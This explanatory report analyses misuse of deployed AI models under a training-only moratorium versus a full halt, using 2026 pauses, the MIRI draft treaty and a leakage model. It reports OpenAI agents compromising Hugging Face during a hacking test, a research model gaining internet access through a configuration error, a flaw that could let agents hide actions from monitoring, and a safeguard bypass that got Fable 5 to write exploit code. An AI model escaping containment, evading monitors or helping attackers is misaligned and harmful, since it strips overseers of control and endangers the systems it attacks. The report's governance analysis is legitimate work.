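# Misuse of deployed AI models during a halt on training new ones

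## What a halt on training stops and what it leaves running

A training-only moratorium stops the training of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) models but leaves existing models in service. A full halt also withdraws the most capable existing models from general use. The choice between them matters chiefly because people can misuse models already in service to break into computer systems, get help with a biological weapon or defraud strangers. A late pause is one that begins when those models can already give serious help with such acts.

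### The life of a model

Developers make a large language model in stages. In pre-training, traditionally the most expensive stage, they feed a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well what comes next. Post-training is further training of this base model, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers show the model worked examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which they grade its attempts at a task and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training can add skills and a habit of refusing harmful requests. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) of the model it reported alignment improvements at both stages, from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement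 learning.

Deployment comes next, often inside the company first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment and lists precautions for each. From here on, a deployed model means one that people outside the developer can use, either through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies build the model into their own products. This access is cheap. Infobae reports in *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) that API customers paid 8 dollars per million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) of input and 40 dollars per million tokens of output for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November 2026.

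Using a model requires no training. The provider's computers run the same unchanged parameters for each request. The software around the model can still change, including the scaffolding, which gives the model tools, memory and a way to chain many steps together so that it can work through a long task. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that better scaffolding can force a developer to update its protections even when the model's own capabilities have not changed.

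The two kinds of halt cut into this sequence at different places:

| Step | Training-only moratorium | Full halt |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a more capable model | Stops | Stops |
| Post-training that adds capability | Stops, if the rule covers it | Stops, if the rule covers it |
| Post-training that only strengthens refusals | Continues | Continues |
| First public release of a strong model finished before the halt | Depends on the rule | Stops |
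| Public service of the most capable models | Continues | Stops |
| Public service of weaker models | Continues | Continues |
| Use of open-weight models that people have downloaded | Continues | Continues |

Post-training uses much less compute than pre-training, so a rule that applies only to very large training runs could miss it. Existing models would then keep gaining skills during the halt.

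A halt that covers only training would also leave developers free to release models they have already trained. The biosecurity group SecureBio reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received the model for testing on 26 October and updated launch candidates on 6 November, and that OpenAI released the model on 17 November. If such a halt had taken effect during that period, when the model's training was nearly complete, OpenAI could still have put it on sale.

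Open-weight models, in the last row of the table, limit what even a full halt can achieve. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models and nobody can recall them.

A full halt need not cut off every user, however. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced a single underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. A full halt would take Fable 5.2 off the market but could leave Mythos 5.2 with the organisations Anthropic has approved, since withdrawal from general use does not rule out restricted access.

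### Safeguards, uplift and distillation

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) divides safeguards against misuse into model-level measures and measures in the system around the model. Refusal training is a model-level safeguard. System-level safeguards include account checks, monitoring, restricted access and classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that read requests or answers and block those in a forbidden category. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic has the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead when Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). For blocked biology requests, it uses Claude Opus 5.

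These layers can fail separately. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that had identical or nearly identical parameters but different protections. An early variant with the system-level biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so customers would not have encountered the gap. Developers could keep making such repairs during a moratorium that covered only training.

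Uplift is how much more a person can do, or how much faster they can do it, with a model than with the other tools available. If a search engine or a textbook would have helped an attacker just as much, the model provides no uplift, even if the conversation looks alarming. Estimates of the harm from keeping deployed models in service therefore depend more on uplift than on the number of bad requests.

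Deployed models can also lead to harm indirectly, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer who ignores the moratorium or isn't bound by it can distil a deployed model for as long as it remains available. UA.News, in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, reports OpenAI as saying that distillation attempts had increased.

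### Misuse and harm that a model does on its own

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. It distinguishes this from misalignment, in which the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. An extreme form of misalignment is what OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

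A halt on training affects misalignment and misuse differently because the two can cause harm at different stages. A misaligned model can do damage before any customer uses it. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. Stopping training and the tests that go with it removes some of that danger. Misuse requires a person with access to a model, and a halt on training alone leaves access to deployed models in place.

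Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its parameters out of the company. Deployed models can also misbehave without a malicious user, and a halt on training alone would not stop that harm either. It needs a separate estimate because the evidence on how people misuse models does not measure it.

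### What models in service had reached by late 2026

A training-only moratorium leaves running whatever models are in service when it starts, so the amount it leaves running depends on its date. The developers' own danger levels give a rough measure of what was in service in the last months of 2026.

OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy that ties protections to what a model can do. At the level called High, OpenAI may not deploy a model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At Critical, the higher level, it must have sufficient safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI states as follows:

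- The model can find previously unknown flaws, and write working exploits for them, at all severity levels and in many well-protected real-world critical systems, with no human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete cyberattack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

A Critical rating from OpenAI does not keep a model out of public use. While OpenAI was still assessing GPT-6 Astra, it noted that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. On 1 September 2026 it designated Astra as its first model at Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model two days after the designation.

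Cheaper models soon reached the same level. By late October OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, also at the Critical level, for $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI said that Terra kept the protections built for Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, the safety document published on 17 November 2026, covers two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes its findings that both models are at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biological and chemical capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first publicly released model at High for AI self-improvement, the capacity to help improve AI systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model at Critical, only to verified customers.

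Starting the moratorium four months later would have made a large difference. A training-only moratorium that began on 1 August 2026 would have left OpenAI's public models at High, although Astra was already far enough into development that its release might have depended on how the rule treated unfinished models. If the same moratorium had begun on 1 December, it would have left several models at Critical in public use, including one priced for bulk office work.

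Models rated Critical also differ in capability. Infobae reported that in an internal test using flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for the lighter Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

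The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provides an outside check. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes its hardest exercise, an attack on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the exercise in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. These results fit the step from High to Critical. However, a setup error placed the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, so the results are stronger evidence of what the models can do after a break-in than of their ability to break in. The institute added that a real attacker would also have to get past the provider's safeguards and avoid or outpace any defenders who were watching.

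Anthropic uses a separate set of levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known kinds of weapon. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's evidence, describes CB-2 as the point at which a well-resourced team can use a model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections on the assumption that it too had reached CB-1. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic decided in November that the more capable Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Claude Opus 5.5 came out between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2, and these decisions place it past CB-1 but short of CB-2.

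The margin below CB-2 is hard to judge. In one of Anthropic's exercises, teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it.

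The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas's *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the 2026 version requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new text sets a higher threshold. A model below it may still considerably help people with some training.

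Companies write these thresholds and decide when a model has crossed them. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve developers, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept, often because the policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A level therefore indicates only roughly what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The harm also depends on how many people get past them and what those people could have done without the model.

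Leakage is the misuse harm that a training-only moratorium permits and a full halt would have prevented. Measuring it means comparing the harm when existing models stay in service with the harm under a full halt, which would have left the public with only weaker models and open-weight copies. To show what the moratorium achieves, the baseline is instead no pause at all, under which developers would have gone on to release stronger models.

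## What pause proposals and the pauses of 2026 did about models in service

Pause proposals have mostly covered training and dealt briefly, if at all, with the models that people already use. One exception is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group best known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, which the paper defines as an AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

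Article I of their draft forbids the parties to develop or deploy superintelligence. A model that helps a criminal break into a company's network falls far short of the draft's definition, so the ban doesn't cover it. Whether such a model can keep running depends on later articles about training and the use of chips.

### Training limits in the MIRI draft

Article IV limits the computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Post-training has a lower limit than training from scratch, and any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

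| Computation in the run | Training a new model from scratch | Post-training, including any training of a model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Approval means written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limited training computation instead. Their upper limit is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

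These rules apply to new training. By the middle of 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and their draft lets people keep using them. For open-weight models, their reason is practical. Nobody can stop people from running parameters they have downloaded, but governments can stop large modifications. That reason doesn't apply to a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer could quickly withdraw it. For these models, Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of existing services, and their commentary lists current versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of chips.

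The draft is milder than the arms treaties it takes as precedents in that Article IV does not require existing models to be scrapped. Scher and colleagues justify a limit below the existing maximum by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships.

Existing models could also improve somewhat during the halt. Anyone may keep chips outside monitored facilities, up to the computing power of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A group of chips that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that it would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small company could therefore legally give an older model a week of extra training. At the same speed, a company willing to break the rules could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, on chips that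 no inspector watches. The limits apply to training for any purpose, including refusal training and distillation, although the coalition's technical body may grant exceptions for activities it considers safe.

The draft is less clear about scaffolding. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Article VIII, on restricted research, concentrates on training methods, but its commentary also includes advances in the algorithms used for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). A developer who built better tools around an old model would probably comply with the articles, but inspectors who followed the commentary could object.

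### Inspecting the chips that run existing models

Article V gives the parties 120 days to gather every larger group of chips into declared facilities. Article VII lets inspectors check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power consumption and network traffic, or rerunning a sample of the declared work. If they cannot establish that a facility is free of forbidden training, its owner must switch off the chips. This is one way the draft could interrupt the service of existing models, but the shutdown is triggered by doubt about training, not by customer misuse.

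One of the checks works because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. If inspectors allow only slow cables, the chips can run models but cannot practically train them. The method is cheap, and it respects privacy because it doesn't reveal what customers ask for, but this also means inspectors can hardly tell a model writing malware from one writing a tax letter.

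Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their draft. They write that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and that nobody knows how hard it would be to monitor inference. They note that AI companies already watch for users who seek help with biological weapons, but that it is unclear how complete this monitoring is. Their case for leaving inference mostly alone rested on their judgment in August 2025 that the models then available did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence just by running.

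They write that this judgement would no longer hold once someone had trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm through inference. At that point, they write, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". They add that such controls would be more invasive than anything in their framework, and give this as a reason to halt early.

By late 2026 OpenAI was selling several models that it rated Critical for cybersecurity. It is debatable whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, since even a successful attack on a well-protected target need not be catastrophic. But if governments took the rating as a sign that it could, they would have to add the rules on inference missing from the 2025 draft before adopting it.

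The choice also reflects the main motive for a halt, which Scher and colleagues say is concern about misalignment. They present reduced misuse as a further benefit. A halt on training does keep future models from giving criminals even more help. They also list strong controls on misuse among the possible conditions for ending the halt, so they expect misuse to persist while it lasts. One optional measure would restrict access directly by barring countries outside the agreement from using models through programming interfaces. Criminals in member countries would keep their access.

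*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Like the MIRI draft, it limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training to 10²³, and counts any training of an older model as post-training. It differs mainly in who decides whether a run can go ahead. An international agency would review runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer could proceed if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. Under the MIRI draft, a run cannot proceed if either country's inspectors fail to reply. An existing model could therefore gain skills somewhat more easily under the book's treaty.

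### Proposals to slow the frontier

Earlier, less detailed proposals also focused on development. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 had been on sale for about a week, and the signatories did not ask OpenAI to withdraw it. The omission mattered less for misuse then, because the models in service were far weaker than those of 2026.

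*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead ties pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question was about development, so an expert could agree and still object to recalling a model that customers had built into their products. The result therefore does not show support for a full halt.

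The proposals of 2026 were looser still. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central request, which the blogger Willison reproduces, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that both companies endorsed the text.

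State lawmakers went further in a letter of 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026). The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree at once on a common framework for pacing and to work together until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capability. Eight days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed evaluators embedded in the companies and coordinated checkpoints for capabilities. His counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI publicly backed it before the day was over.

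*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) observes that these proposals concern the pace of capability development and do not settle how to stop a system already in operation. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may resume. US state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, and the June 2026 federal executive order on frontier AI gives nobody the power to order a deployed model off the market.

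Perez also used two language models from different laboratories to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. For economic, informational and societal harms, where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and for agentic systems, which act through tools with little supervision, it was mostly technical capacity. The incidents range far beyond misuse of chatbots, so the 80% does not measure how often providers cut off criminals. The distinction between authority and capacity is still useful for a moratorium, because a company that hosts a model on its own computers can technically switch it off, and the remaining question is who can legally make it do so.

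### OpenAI's training pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold longer, until 28 August according to its later *Path to Astra*. After concluding on 7 August that the unreleased Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI also suspended many internal uses of that model until they met stricter security rules.

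Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued during the halt. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The halt was thus a very short, partial, training-only moratorium within a single company.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing costs of investigating the attack alone probably came to between $4 million and $15 million. These are research and security costs. OpenAI announced no loss of sales, and there is little reason to expect a large one in those two weeks, since the public service kept running.

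The pause may have affected misuse indirectly by delaying the models that OpenAI was preparing for release, which would have made criminals wait longer for stronger help. Two weeks without training could directly delay those models by about two weeks at most, and by less if the company later made up the time. People who wanted to misuse the models already in service kept the same access to them. By 3 September they also had a stronger model to try, because OpenAI had released Astra, although with safeguards against advanced cyberattacks.

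The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. OpenAI had also stopped employees and research systems from running some of its frontier models, but the word "internal" implies that customers' use had continued.

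During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. One weakness was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, including systems built with popular web software. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions. The pause therefore helped defenders a little, by removing a flaw that someone might have used a deployed model to find, but its main purpose was to contain OpenAI's own agents. On 22 October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds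 of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI kept releasing models after training resumed, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Neither pause lasted long enough to show how a sustained moratorium would affect the supply of stronger models.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The reverse case came before either of OpenAI's pauses. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Three days later the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on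 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models would remain available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers than before. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

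The order restricted access and did not mention training, so Anthropic could train a safeguard while the model was out of service. The success of that work helped bring the model back. A full halt could work the same way if governments made each model's return depend on evidence about its safeguards. In Perez's view, existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect staged return.

Anthropic's main objection concerns leakage. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is older and much smaller. All the other Anthropic models it tested stayed in service. So for these tasks, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little or nothing that an attacker could not get from other models.

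Anthropic had a stake in this result, which applies only to what the Amazon researchers had extracted. The company considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. If someone had found a technique that broadly unlocked those abilities in Fable 5, the weaker models would have been poor substitutes and the suspension would have prevented much more misuse. Anthropic had seen no such technique by the end of June, though it expected people to find one eventually. The government's decision is easier to defend as a precaution against that possibility than as a response to what the researchers had demonstrated.

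Perez reports that, in a milder intervention in the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI complied under protest. The delay relied on voluntary agreements with federal testers. Delaying a finished model avoids the disruption of a recall because no customers depend on it yet. A training-only moratorium could also require such delays with little added burden, which would close one of its larger gaps.

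### What a developer gives up by switching a model off

In the 2026 cases, developers voluntarily halted training and internal use, but a public model went out of service only because a government ordered it. One explanation is financial. A company spends money on training in the hope of recovering it later, so a pause postpones future income, though the company may also fall behind its rivals. If it withdraws its best model, it loses income at once, and its customers can move to a competitor within hours.

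Fear of rivals already deters companies from pausing training, which is a smaller sacrifice than withdrawing models from service. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but also a belief that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI presented the safety measures it announced in August as part of a broader tightening of standards, and Pachocki said it was urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company. Forlini writes that he also told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across laboratories and countries. A company acting alone would find it harder to keep its models out of service than to pause training,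 and it would also achieve less, since misusers could switch suppliers as easily as paying customers.

Anthropic obeyed the June order the same day and accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. But it disagreed that a narrow bypass justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. The company preferred to keep the model on sale and accept the drawbacks of stronger safeguards. It already kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, a policy that it said carried real costs with customers, and set its classifiers so strictly that they blocked many harmless requests.

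Revenue may not have been the deciding reason OpenAI kept ChatGPT running during its pauses of August and September. Its agents had escaped from research systems, so the company stopped the activity where the danger arose. Withdrawing ChatGPT would not have fixed a faulty test environment. OpenAI would probably have kept the public service running even if it had earned nothing, and the pauses are weak evidence of how the company would respond to serious misuse by customers.

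The suspension of Fable 5 is an equally poor guide to the revenue at stake in a full halt. The model had been available for three days, too short for most companies to build it into their products, and customers could use Anthropic's other models instead. Anthropic published no estimate of lost sales. A full halt that withdrew a model after six months of use, along with competing models, would disrupt far more businesses. But no developer would lose customers to a rival's equivalent model, a risk that accounts for much of the reluctance to act alone.

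### Misuse with and without the model

To estimate leakage from events like these, a researcher would need to count the harm during a period when a strong model was in public use and during a comparable period when it was not. OpenAI's pauses do not allow this comparison, because its deployed models ran throughout. If misuse rose or fell between July and October 2026, the release of Astra or a change in safeguards might have caused it, rather than the training pauses.

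The Fable 5 suspension at least includes periods with and without service. However, the three days of service before the order are too few for a baseline, and they were unusual because curious users and professional testers were looking for weaknesses. The period after 1 July is longer, but Anthropic had changed the classifier by then, so the model was harder to misuse than before the suspension.

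A harder problem is that people can switch to other models. Suppose that 100 people a week had been trying to use Fable 5 for attacks and that all of them moved to weaker models on 12 June. Anthropic's count of misuse on Fable 5 would have fallen to zero because nobody could use it, but the total number of attempts would have stayed the same. The suspension would have prevented only the additional damage those people could have done with Fable 5 compared with the weaker models. Counting attempts does not measure that difference, and a single provider cannot see the attempts that moved to its competitors.

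Records from victims would avoid the blind spot, since a company can report a break-in whichever model the attacker used. But victims often cannot tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one. Attackers may also prepare for weeks before they strike, and victims may take weeks more to notice. A suspension of less than three weeks could therefore end before victims would have noticed most of the attacks it prevented.

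## Does continued misuse cancel a pause's benefit or only limit it?

The pauses of 2026 were too short and too partial for anyone to measure leakage directly, so any estimate has to start by comparing what would happen with and without a pause. Most people who misuse a deployed model during a pause would also have misused it, or its successor, if developers had kept training. Their misuse means the pause achieves less than a full halt could have. The pause would lose all its benefit only if it caused enough extra misuse to leave the world no better off than without it.

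### Comparing three worlds

Choose a period, such as the year after a moratorium would begin. Call the expected harm from misuse in one month the misuse hazard, and add it up over the period in three versions of the world:

- N is the total with no pause. Developers keep releasing stronger models.
- M is the total under a training-only moratorium. Existing models stay in service, but developers train nothing stronger.
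- F is the total under a full halt. The public has only weaker models and open-weight copies.

Subtraction gives the quantities of interest:

- Benefit of the training-only moratorium = N − M
- Leakage = M − F
- Benefit of the full halt = N − F = (N − M) + (M − F)

Leakage, F, does not appear in the first line, so no amount of it can make the moratorium's benefit negative. Leakage is a benefit the moratorium fails to deliver. The moratorium's benefit is cancelled only if M is at least as large as N.

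People who object that criminals still have the models are describing leakage, and the remedy is to withdraw those models or protect them better. People who object that a pause makes misuse worse are claiming that M exceeds N. If they are right, governments should not pause at all as far as misuse is concerned.

The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) similarly separates state hazard, the danger from each month a model of a given capability is in use, from step hazard, the danger from each gain in capability. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Gan applies the distinction to loss of control, but misuse behaves like state hazard because it accumulates for as long as people can use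 the model.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that the misuse hazard is 1 unit a month when the moratorium would begin and that without a pause it doubles every 8 months. When a hazard starts at h and doubles every D months, its total over T months is

h × (D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1).

If the misuse hazard starts at 1 unit a month (h = 1) and doubles every 8 months (D = 8), it totals 21.1 units over 12 months (T = 12) without a pause. A training-only moratorium that holds the hazard at 1 lowers the total to 12 units, a reduction of 9.1. If a full halt leaves 0.3 units a month from open-weight models, it lowers the total to 3.6 units, a reduction of 17.5. The training-only moratorium therefore achieves 52% of the full halt's reduction, and the remaining 8.4 units are leakage.

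To cancel the 9.1-unit benefit, the moratorium would have to raise the year's average hazard to about 1.76 times its starting level (21.1 ÷ 12). A smaller increase would only reduce the benefit.

The hazard probably wouldn't stay exactly constant during a moratorium, because attackers may learn to get more out of the same model and developers may improve its safeguards. The table varies one assumption at a time.

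| Assumption | No pause (N) | Moratorium (M) | Full halt (F) | Benefit (N − M) | Leakage (M − F) | Share of full halt's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard stays at 1 under the moratorium | 21.1 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 52% |
| Better use of the same models doubles it every 24 months | 21.1 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 10.7 | 39% |
| Better safeguards halve it in 12 months | 21.1 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 71% |
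| Hazard stays at 1, but open-weight models leave 0.8 a month | 21.1 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 79% |

The moratorium prevents no more misuse in the last row than in the first. Its share is larger only because a full halt prevents less when the public can download a model nearly as good. The second row slightly understates the moratorium's share, because people would also learn to use open-weight models better, which would raise the full halt's total to 4.3.

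The benefit also depends on how long the pause lasts. Under the first row's assumptions, a six-month pause achieves 31% of the benefit of a full halt, and a two-year pause achieves 77%. At the start, the deployed models are nearly as dangerous as the ones developers would otherwise be releasing, so halting training prevents little harm. This difference in danger grows as the pause continues.

A single hazard figure also hides large differences between kinds of misuse. Fraud causes many small losses, while most of the expected harm from biological misuse may come from a very unlikely attack that kills a great many people. Analysts should do the calculation separately for each kind, since a moratorium could prevent most of the growth in one and little in another.

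### Ways a pause could make misuse worse

For M to exceed N, the pause must cause harm that would not have occurred without it. This could happen in several ways.

**Rivals outside the pause catch up.** Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that is six months behind the leading country. Its progress each month is the sum of two parts:

- its own research, which depends on its computing power and the ability of its models
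- diffusion, meaning the knowledge it picks up from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month

Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion fades, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the equation to it.

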